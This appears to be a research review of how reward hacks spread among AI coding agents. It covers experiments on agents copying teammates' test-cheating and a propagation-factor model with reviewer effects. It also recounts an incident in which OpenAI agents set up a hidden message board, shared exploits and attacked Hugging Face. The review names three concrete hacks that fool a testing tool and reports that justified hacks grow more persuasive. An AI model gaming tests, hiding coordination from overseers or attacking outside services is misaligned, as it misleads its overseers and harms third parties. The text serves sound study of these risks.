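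The comparison between 94% and 4% has another weakness. The file contained what teammates had actually done, so agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat. Agents who saw one were in teams where somebody had already cheated, perhaps because the problem made cheating easy. The gap in cheating between agents who saw only honest work (4%) and agents who saw nothing (33%) is suspiciously large. Honest examples may have discouraged cheating, but those teams may also have had problems that tempted fewer agents.

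Later experiments avoid this weakness, because Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number. With 78 agents in each condition, the cheating rates were:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, the example raised cheating from 44% to 96%. That is a better estimate of its effect than the jump from 7% to 94%. In all three models, the first cheat produced at least 80% of the total rise. If agents were just following the majority, the second and third cheats should have mattered more. Removing two of three cheats from a company's shared file should therefore help little.

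Vaid also pooled ten comparisons covering 1,779 agents. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 119 (95% interval 72 to 197), which would raise a 10% cheating rate to about 93%. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

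In the first experiment, where some agents saw a working cheat, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The agents copied only the idea of fitting the faulty test, so a search for identical code would miss much of the spread.

### Whether the cheating carries over to new work

An agent that copies a cheat on one broken problem would do more damage if it went on to cheat elsewhere, so Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on it if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first file had been empty.

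The effect mostly disappeared in a separate experiment, where the first agent wrote notes and a new agent worked on the second problem with only those notes. The new agents cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it had not. With 168 agents in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

This makes sense if the habit is in the text of the conversation. The model's weights don't change, so an agent that never reads the earlier conversation can pick up the habit only from the notes. An agent that keeps one conversation going for days would be more exposed than a series of agents that start afresh. Passing on only notes doesn't reliably prevent copying, though, because an agent might write down the cheat as a useful technique, and a shared memory that stores accepted code would show later agents the example.

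### Copying from models trained to hack

Vaid's cheats were simple, and the agents could probably have invented them on their own. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, studied hacks that attack the testing software itself. They asked whether a hack that one model learns in training can spread to models that never had that training.

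They made their source agents in three steps. First, they trained small open-weight models on about 47,000 invented documents about coding and testing, which mentioned three hacks that fool a common testing tool. Then they taught the models to follow instructions, using 50,000 ordinary conversations with references to the hacks filtered out. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on difficult competition problems, with instructions that didn't mention hacking and a grader that all three hacks could fool. All four models they trained this way learned to hack, even though the documents had described the hacks as misbehaviour.

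One of the three hacks ends the test run early with a signal that means success. Another returns an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The third adds a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes in the test report. Hu and colleagues counted a program as hacked only if it contained one of these hacks, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 such labels by hand, and all were correct.

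Hu and colleagues used two of the trained models as sources. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly used the settings file, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly ended the run early. They paired these sources with fourteen target models that had not had this training, and tested four routes by which shortcuts could pass from source to target.

In one-step copying, the target read three, five or ten of the source's passing programs before writing its own. The programs solved other problems, so the target could not reuse an answer. The target was told that they came from the team's library of solutions that had passed the automated grader, and there was no rule against gaming the tests.

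The feedback route started the same way, but whenever the target's program failed, the target received the error report and tried again, for up to eight rounds. In the shared-memory set-up, the source and target worked on the same series of twelve tasks and could look up each other's past submissions and results. In the last set-up, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the target wrote the code.

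These are the results for eight of the targets with the Qwen source, as percentages. The first two columns use ten example programs, and in the last the coder gets one attempt.

| Target | One-step | During feedback | Shared memory | From a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
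| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 16.0 |

The one-step column shows that a small model can pass a hack to a far more capable one, but copying is uneven, with several targets close to zero. As a control, Hu and colleagues used sources that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. Those sources rarely hacked, and no target then hacked more than 2.1% of the time. So the targets hacked because the example programs contained hacks, and not just because a small model had written weak code.

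The feedback column leaves out every task on which the target's first program passed. Many of Claude Opus 4.7's hacks passed on the first attempt and were therefore excluded, so it appears to hack less with feedback. GPT-5.5 almost never used the hack at first, but after an honest failure it did so on about a quarter of the remaining tasks, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed. That estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points across three runs.

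Feedback alone probably doesn't explain this. When coders worked from an ordinary planner's plans and received error reports and repeated attempts, they used one of the three hacks on at most 1% of problems. That test didn't include GPT-5.5, because filters on OpenAI's service blocked it, so the comparison is indirect for the model where it matters most.

Agents copied less through shared memory than through one-step reading. One likely reason is that the memory started empty and then filled with the target's own honest work as well as the source's hacks, whereas every example in the one-step test came from the source.

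The models rank differently when the hack comes from a plan instead of example code. Llama-3.3-70B ignored the hack in example code but carried it out in 16% of cases when a plan described it, and in 41% when both planner and coder could revise their work. Claude Opus 4.7 carried it out in 85% of cases with example code but only 6% with a single plan. A weaker model may fail to recognise a trick in someone else's files but follow an explicit instruction to use it, while a stronger one may adopt a team's coding conventions without much thought but balk when a plan spells out their purpose. Hu and colleagues did not test this interpretation, but it fits the results. It also implies that cleaning up shared code would not protect a team whose planner proposes hacks.

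### Why the same companies' models look different in the two studies

In Vaid's study, the OpenAI models cheated and Claude never did. In the study by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the most in the one-step test, while GPT-5.5 barely copied. Given these contrasting results, neither study alone is good evidence about which company's models are safer.

The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5, a later release. Susceptibility had already fallen sharply between earlier versions, and Hu and colleagues measured 84.9% for Opus 4.7 and 17.4% for Opus 5 under identical one-step conditions. Vaid also tested GPT-5.6 models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, but not GPT-5.5.

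The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against gaming the tests and an approved way to give up. The target coders in the other study had neither, and their prompt recommended the hacked programs as references. An agent that follows stated rules closely but otherwise adopts its team's conventions could score zero in the first study and high in the second.

The studies also differed in whether agents needed to cheat. An honest program could pass the tests that Hu and colleagues used, and a strong programmer would often write one without help, but no honest program could pass Vaid's task. GPT-5.5's behaviour suggests that this difference matters, because when given feedback it began using the hack once its honest attempts had failed. All thirteen models that Thaman tested also hacked more on harder variants of the tasks, which supports the same conclusion.

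Finally, the studies counted different hacks. Vaid's agents cheated mainly by fitting their code to a particular test. Hu and colleagues looked for three other tricks, so a model could hard-code answers often and still score zero in their table.

The studies differ in so many ways that neither one's rates apply to the other's setting. In both, some models that rarely hack on their own do so often after seeing a teammate's hack.

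### Permission or a method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the accepted label as a sign that the team tolerates the cheat, whatever the written rule says. Or they may learn the method from the record, since every correct program failed and a teammate's cheat gave them an example of code that passed.

The two can be pulled apart, at least roughly, because Vaid ran conditions with approval and no example, and others with an example and no approval. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheating rates were:

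| | No sign of approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| No example in view | 6% (4 of 68) | 44% (30 of 68) |
| Teammate's cheat in view | 64% (54 of 84) | 96% (81 of 84) |

Small differences between the four figures mean little, because the figures come from three experiments and one group consists of lone agents. But it is clear enough that approval or an example alone raises cheating a great deal, and that the two together bring it close to 100%.

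Permission cannot fully explain the copying, since 64% of agents cheated with no label and no sentence about acceptance. Most agents even copied a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. Learning a new method cannot fully explain it either, because Luna fitted its program to a faulty test in 44% of cases without an example. For a model like that, the example probably works less by teaching the technique than by making it an obvious thing to try.

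The agents' written reasoning suggests that they copied the shortcut because they thought it was permitted. Some wrote that past team records suggested the approach "was deemed acceptable". But models' stated reasons often differ from the real causes of their behaviour, so Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label. Vaid also tested one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity. The probe's scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told outright that it could cheat on the tests. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49 (interval 0.36 to 0.61), and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap a lot, so the label's own contribution is uncertain. Both scores are well above zero, which suggests that an unlabelled cheat also registers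 partly as permission.

Agents copied a cheat almost as readily when it was presented as their own work as when it was presented as a teammate's, which is surprising. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was recorded as their own earlier attempt. Peer influence therefore seems to explain only a small part of the effect.

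A third possibility is that agents treat accepted code as evidence about the task. An agent that sees a teammate's odd-looking answer pass may conclude that the test was right and that it   had misread the problem. In one of Vaid's experiments, when the record included a note admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra, though only from 95% to 81% in Luna. Such a note would stop agents that copied because they had misjudged the problem, but not agents that just wanted to pass. The note may also have worked as a mild warning, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It does fit Chen and colleagues' finding that, with faulty tests, the most common failure was a model deciding that its first, correct reading of the problem was wrong.

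Agents also cheated more when they saw honest work fail. When they could see that six honest teammates' code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Those agents had seen no example or approval of cheating, only correct work failing the test.

How a hack looks also affects whether agents copy it. In Vaid's study, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Hu and colleagues similarly found that, with ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the Qwen model's settings file 85% of the time but the Gemma model's early exit only 19% of the time. They point out that a settings file looks like ordinary testing equipment that any project might reuse, whereas a bare command to quit has no visible connection to the problem. The shortcuts that spread best may therefore be those that look most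 like normal work, which human reviewers are also most likely to overlook.

An ordinary company code repository has nearly all of these ingredients. It holds working code in the house style, and the code's presence there is a sign to an agent that somebody or something approved it.

### Conformity beyond coding tasks

Both studies used only programming tasks. Hu and colleagues deliberately trained their sources to cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so neither study shows how often a first cheat appears in real deployments. Both are preprints, one by a small team and the other by a single author, and Luna accounts for 16,129 of Vaid's 20,111 agents. Studies of other kinds of influence between agents help show how general the effect might be, although most are less closely related to reward hacking.

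The closest study is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Buying from the cheaper supplier takes no special technique, so other agents can only influence a model's choice here by making the violation seem permitted or by changing the consequences it expects.

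When the assistant had read that the fine was small and an audit unlikely, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two of the twelve models (41 points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok). Bad examples did less harm here than in Vaid's study, perhaps because hearing that another company escaped an audit encourages an agent less than seeing its own team's grader accept a shortcut.

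De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the pull of the majority directly. They showed an agent the opinions of every other agent in a group, asked which of two opinions it supported, and repeated this many times with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Let $m$ be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone else supports the second option to 1 if everyone supports the first. The chance that an agent chooses the first option closely followed

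$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority and $h$ is the model's own preference. Take $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$. With the group evenly split, the agent chooses the first option 69% of the time. If 95% of the others support the second option, it chooses the first only about 6% of the time. A group that starts out heavily on the second side will then tend to stay there, even though every agent in it leans towards the first.

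Gemma 3 27B could become trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on about 30%. De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In one example, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to their opinion, and the group did not move back after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect because the model's own preference was too strong.

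If shortcuts behaved like these opinions, a team could keep hacking after the agent that introduced the hack had gone. But the agents risked nothing by holding these opinions, since they had no task to complete and no rule to break, and they answered only with a choice. Vaid's agents also needed only one example, which looks different from following a majority.

Group size can affect agents' behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from single agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, paired agents from a larger group and gave them points for choosing the same word. The group sometimes exaggerated the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference that no single agent had shown. Llama agents that individually leaned towards one word of a pair settled on the other in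 groups of six or more. Flint and colleagues call this misalignment, meaning only that individual and group choices in the game differed, and make no claim about human values. For reward hacking, the result matters mostly for testing, because a trial with three agents may not predict what thirty will do.

Agents can also influence one another in ways that would be hard to spot. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told one agent to love a number that its model associated with lions, then had it start a conversation along a chain of six agents. Agents further down the chain named lions as their favourite animal more often than usual, even though no message had mentioned lions, and the effect weakened with each step. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that agents could also spread goals openly, through ordinary messages and through files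 that survive when an agent's context is cleared. Both studies planted something meant to spread, but a reward hack doesn't need to be designed that way, because agents have their own reason to adopt any shortcut that passes the checks on their work.

The effect of copying is much harder to show outside the laboratory, because agents are not randomly assigned what they read. In 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read the exploits were therefore probably more willing than average to use them, and some might have found an exploit on their own anyway.

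## When a shortcut grows and when it dies out

A shortcut can disappear even if some agents copy it. Each copy joins a record that also holds honest work, and the next agent reads only part of that record. The shortcut becomes more common only if its share of the work agents see grows with each round of copying. Hu and colleagues derived a simple condition for this growth and tested it on chains of coding agents.

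### The propagation factor

Suppose agents work in rounds. In each round, an agent reads $k$ programs that passed the tests in the previous round, then writes a program for a different problem. Let $x$ be the share of all programs that passed in the previous round that contain a hack. While $x$ is small, an agent sees one hack with probability about $kx$ and almost never sees two.

The result depends on two more quantities. Write $\theta_1$ for the chance that an agent submits a working hack after seeing exactly one, and $u_0$ for the chance that an agent that has seen no hacks submits an honest program that passes. In the next round, about $kx\theta_1$ of the agents submit hacks and about $u_0$ submit honest programs that pass. Failed programs drop out, because agents see only work that passed. The new share of hacked work is therefore

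$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x=R\,x.$$

The propagation factor $R$ is the multiple by which a small share of hacked work changes from one round to the next. The share grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

For example, suppose 1,000 agents each read five programs, 1% of all programs contain hacks, and an agent that sees a hack copies it 10% of the time. About 50 agents see a hack and 5 copy it. If agents solve 90% of their tasks honestly, the new programs include 5 hacks and about 900 honest solutions, so the hacked share falls from 1% to about 0.55%. If they solve only 20% honestly, there are about 200 honest solutions for the same 5 hacks, and the share rises to about 2.4%. The formula gives an $R$ of 0.56 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, although agents copy hacks at the same rate in both.

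With five programs on view, $R$ takes these values:

| Chance of copying a single hack | 90% of tasks solved honestly | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |

$R$ describes only how hacks spread while they are rare. Hu and colleagues point out that a shortcut with $R$ below 1 can still grow if it starts from a larger share, because agents then often see several hacks at once. Suppose agents copy a hack 10% of the time when they see one and 90% of the time when they see two or more, and otherwise solve 90% of tasks honestly. $R$ is still 0.56. A hacked share of 5% shrinks to 4.5% in the next round, but a share of 10% grows to about 12%, and a share of 30% to about 49%. A company could test such agents with a few planted hacks, watch the hacks die out, and wrongly conclude that a larger number in its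 repository would die out too.

### Hard tasks and capable agents

Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest programs alongside them. Hard tasks may also make agents more likely to copy hacks. GPT-5.5, for instance, rarely used the hack it had seen until its own honest attempt had failed.

If a task is impossible, $u_0$ is zero and $R$ has no finite value. Every program that passes is then a hack, even if few agents hack. Vaid used such tasks, where every correct program failed a faulty test. For these tasks, researchers have to measure spread by the share of all agents that hack.

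A more capable model solves more tasks honestly, which lowers $R$, but it is also better at recognising a hack and making it work, which raises $R$. If an upgrade raises the share of tasks that agents solve honestly from 20% to 40%, and they still copy a single hack 5% of the time, $R$ falls from 1.25 to 0.63. If the upgrade also raises copying to 15%, $R$ rises to about 1.9. The outcome also depends on how willing agents are to use a hack, so we can't predict it from a model's score on a capability test.

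### How a reviewer changes the factor

Now suppose a reviewer checks every program that passes the tests, and other agents see only what the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer accepts a fraction $f$ of the hacks and a fraction $g$ of the honest programs, the two kinds of work reach the record in the proportions $kx\theta_1f$ and $u_0g$. The new factor is

$$R_{\text{reviewed}}=R\,\frac{f}{g}.$$

Hu and colleagues prove the same result. A reviewer that accepts 20% of hacks and 80% of honest work cuts an $R$ of 2.5 to about 0.63, so the shortcut dies out. If the reviewer becomes stricter and accepts only 40% of honest work, but still accepts 20% of hacks, $R$ is 1.25 and the shortcut grows. Rejecting half of all programs at random leaves $R$ unchanged. The reviewer has to be selective because rejecting honest programs leaves fewer of them to dilute the hacks.

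The formula assumes that agents can't see rejected work. In Vaid's experiments, rejected work stayed in the record, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. The formula also treats $f$ as fixed, though a reviewer may accept more hacks if agents give better excuses for them.

### What happened after the original hacker had left

Hu and colleagues tested whether hacks would last by building chains of agents. A model trained to hack passed its programs to the first of six ordinary coders, and each coder passed its own programs to the next. All six coders used the same model, and only the first saw the original hacker's work. Each coder read three, five or ten programs that had passed the leaky tests on other problems, with any hacks left in.

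On the full set of 163 problems, honest programs generally diluted the hacks along the chain. Hu and colleagues then ran chains on only the problems each model found hard, meaning those it solved honestly in at most four of eight attempts. Hacks often survived in these chains. With the Qwen model's settings file, hacking remained high in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and declined but persisted in several other models. With the Gemma model's early exit, hacking persisted in Claude Opus 5 and grew substantially in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether coders read three, five or ten programs.

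The hack changed as it moved along the Gemini chains. At first it was usually a bare command to quit. Later coders placed the command inside otherwise normal code and added comments explaining why it belonged there. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the comments from 0 (no justification) to 5 (plausibly convincing to a careful engineer). Justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, although the coders had no instructions to write them.

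The later version was also much more contagious. Hu and colleagues gave fresh models ten programs from either the original Gemma hacker or the sixth Gemini coder in a chain. These are the percentages of submissions that contained a hack:

| Model reading the programs | Original hacker | Sixth coder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 15.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6 | 43.8 |
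| Claude Opus 5 | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

A safety test that used only the original hack would therefore have badly underestimated the risk for some models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, because the surrounding code had also changed.

### Measured values of R

To estimate $R$, Hu and colleagues gave a model five programs to read, one of them hacked, and counted how often it submitted a hack. They then gave it five honest programs and counted how often it passed honestly. They did this for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the full and the hard problems, using hacks with and without written justifications.

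Seven of the eight estimates of $R$ were below 1. The exception was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34), for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the hack came with a justification. As these estimates predict, hacking rose sharply between the second and third coders in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains on hard problems and stayed high, but died down in the other cases.

The interval is wide, but all of it is above 1. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, a reviewer would have to accept hacks less than 29% as often as honest work. At the upper end of the interval, the threshold falls to 16%.

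In a more demanding test, Hu and colleagues also diluted the hacks on purpose. They took the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains on hard problems and added known honest solutions to the work available to each new coder. Their formula predicted that hacks would stop growing once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidate programs. Hacking grew with none added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, no chain was passing on hacks by the third coder. Each condition had only three chains, but the result is good evidence that honest work holds back a hack by diluting it.

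### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Hu and colleagues' chains had one coder at each step. Vaid tested larger groups by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether it had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted correct code, leaving 191 live agents in each network.

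On one programming problem, the honest agents posted no warnings, and the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, there was no cheating in 3,055 observations (about 764 agents in four networks, each counted once per round).

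Most of the initial 11% must have cheated without seeing a cheat. Only the planted cheat's six neighbours, at most 3% of the live agents, could see it in that first round, which leaves at least 8%. Group size doesn't explain this, since Vaid found that large teams with an empty record almost never cheated (2 of 159 agents). More likely, these agents discovered the cheat independently after watching honest work fail. Vaid's separate test showed that watching honest work fail is enough to prompt some cheating.

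This also makes the 44% and 2% figures harder to compare. If at least 8% of agents cheated without a cheating neighbour in the first round, the overall figure of 2% must also include networks where almost nobody cheated, such as those on the second problem, so part of the gap may come from differences between the problems. The rise to 30% still suggests copying, especially since Vaid's other experiments showed directly that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

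The cheating rate grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round, but this isn't an estimate of $R$ because the agents worked on the same problem throughout, so an agent that had cheated once could simply cheat again.

The second problem shows how much the task matters. The planted agent's neighbours saw a cheat there too, and several of them would have cheated if they had copied it 44% of the time. A propagation factor therefore depends on the model, the task and the shortcut, so a company can't measure it once and apply it everywhere.

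### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula for $R$ assumes that agents never discover the hack on their own. They do in Vaid's networks, and they will in any population that keeps meeting the same broken test. If independent discovery adds a share $c$ each round, the hacked share follows roughly $x_{\text{next}}=c+Rx$. When $R$ is below 1, the hacked share settles at $c/(1-R)$. With 1% new discoveries per round, that is just over 2% for an $R$ of 0.56 and 10% for 0.9. Copying therefore multiplies the background rate of hacking even though copying alone could not sustain the hack.

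The formula also assumes that an agent always responds the same way to a given number of hacks. This assumption failed in the Gemini chains, where $R$ rose from below 1 to 3.40 once the hack came with a justification. A hack that is dying out could therefore recover if an agent writes a more convincing version in time.

Responses also depend on how much an agent reads. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running a small Mistral model how many of their contacts had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it too. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The task didn't involve hacking, but the result suggests that a copying rate measured in agents that read five programs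 may not predict what an agent that reads fifty will do.

Another assumption is that agents mix at random, but real agents read their own team's files far more than anyone else's. Baumann and Starnini found that predictions based on an average response were inaccurate, and that the errors grew as the number of contacts varied more between agents. Predictions that used the response measured for each number of contacts closely matched the full simulations. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when neighbours tended to share neighbours, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

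Finally, the formula assumes that new work completely replaces the old each round, but real repositories keep files for years. If hacked and honest files last equally long, the threshold is still 1 but the hacked share changes more slowly. If each round replaces a tenth of the files, an $R$ of 2.5 makes that share grow by only 15% per round, which would give engineers more time to notice the hack. If they delete hacked files faster than honest ones, the threshold rises above 1.

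### How far the comparison with epidemics goes

The propagation factor resembles the basic reproduction number of a disease, $R_0$, which is the average number of people that one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Both have a threshold at 1. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that $R_0$ is not a biological constant of a pathogen, because it also depends on behaviour and environment. Researchers rarely measure it directly. The same cautions apply to a shortcut's propagation factor.

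*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies an epidemic model to unsafe behaviour among agents. In its simplest form, $R_0=dq$, where $d$ is the number of other agents one affected agent passes its work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and $q$ is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. If an affected agent reaches eight others and each has a 10% chance of adopting the behaviour, $R_0$ is 0.8, and one initial case leads on average to five cases in total, including itself. The model allows for spontaneous new cases and for recovery without lasting immunity, which suits agents that lose their memory when a session ends.

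An idea that can spread in one step can also fail to spread over several. In one experiment in *Mind Viruses*, an agent with a planted idea could message only one teammate, who had to pass the idea on to the rest. Adoption was low, largely because the idea often failed to spread from that teammate to the others. A reward hack can spread more easily through a shared record, since an agent only has to submit its work for others to see the hack.

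The biggest difference from an epidemic is that hacks compete with honest work. $R_0$ counts new cases per case, while Hu and colleagues' factor measures whether hacks are gaining on honest programs when agents can read only a limited amount. That makes the spread of hacks closer to the competition between behaviours during a model's training. A hack can change as it spreads, as a virus does, but an agent can improve it deliberately and within a single step. People can also end a hack's spread at once by repairing the test it exploits, which has no real equivalent in disease.

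Adding links between agents doesn't necessarily increase spread. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim in groups of six agents running Grok 4.3. As the number of links per agent rose from two to four to five, the average number of neighbours that adopted the claim directly rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. One in three exposed neighbours adopted it at every level, so the increase came entirely from extra exposure. That rate was built into the experiment, because the agents saw reliability scores for each claim and followed them in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues also proved that adding links does not change the threshold for spread if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts. Similarly, giving coding agents access to ten times as many files would not raise $k$ if they still read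 only five.

The number of agents does not appear in $R$, but it affects whether a shortcut survives long enough to grow. In the earlier example with an $R$ of 2.5, hacks made up 1% of the work and each agent had about a 0.5% chance of submitting one in the next round. With 100 agents, there is a 61% chance that none does and the hack dies out by luck. With 10,000 agents, about 50 hacks are likely and the chance of getting none is negligible. A larger population is also more likely to discover the hack. Harm could therefore compound as the population grows, even if $R$ stays the same.

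### What nobody has measured in deployed agents

Nobody has published a propagation factor for reward hacking among deployed agents. Hu and colleagues' estimates cover two Gemini models, one kind of hack and one deliberately leaky set of tests. Wu and colleagues say measuring contact rates, recovery rates and $R_0$ would require experiments on clusters of agents with detailed logging.

*MoltNet* (2026) follows 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Early hostile posts in a thread significantly increased conflict in the replies, so some kinds of behaviour spread among deployed agents. But the study tracked tone and social behaviour, and existing field data don't show whether shortcuts that pass a check on real work also spread.

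For ordinary coding agents, the missing quantities include how much of each other's work they read, how much of that work already contains hacks, how often they discover a hack on their own, how long a hack stays in a repository, and how often reviewers accept real hacks and real honest work. A company could estimate most of these from its own logs and a careful audit. The copying rate $\theta_1$ is harder to estimate, because the company would have to show hacks to randomly chosen agents and keep those agents' work out of its products.

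## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents found each other

The largest known case of agents sharing reward hacks happened inside OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to cheat. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in the experiments by Vaid and by Hu and colleagues, nobody had planted a cheat for the agents to copy.

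Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. The outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

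### From a request for a file to a message board

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note requesting it in a shared service that agents used to install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own. They could use the service as a message board without breaking into anything.

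OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which also wiped the board. The leaders handling the outage did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

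Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of 8 July. About five hours later, an agent that knew nothing of those messages started a second board, which became the main one. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

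The board had 76 agents after six hours, and much of the later increase came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The new agents still had to find the board and decide to use it, but existing members didn't recruit all of them, so these numbers shouldn't be read as the growth curve of an epidemic.

The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July, and most of the agents using the board at the time took part. Early the next morning, many of them stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

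### Why the agents cheated together

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a particular security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag.

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The 22% is lower than the developers' estimate of the share of tasks that were impossible, possibly because agents had reached some flags by unintended routes and OpenAI counted those answers as correct.

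An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, and there are no honest solutions mixed in with the hacks. These agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to end up on the board.

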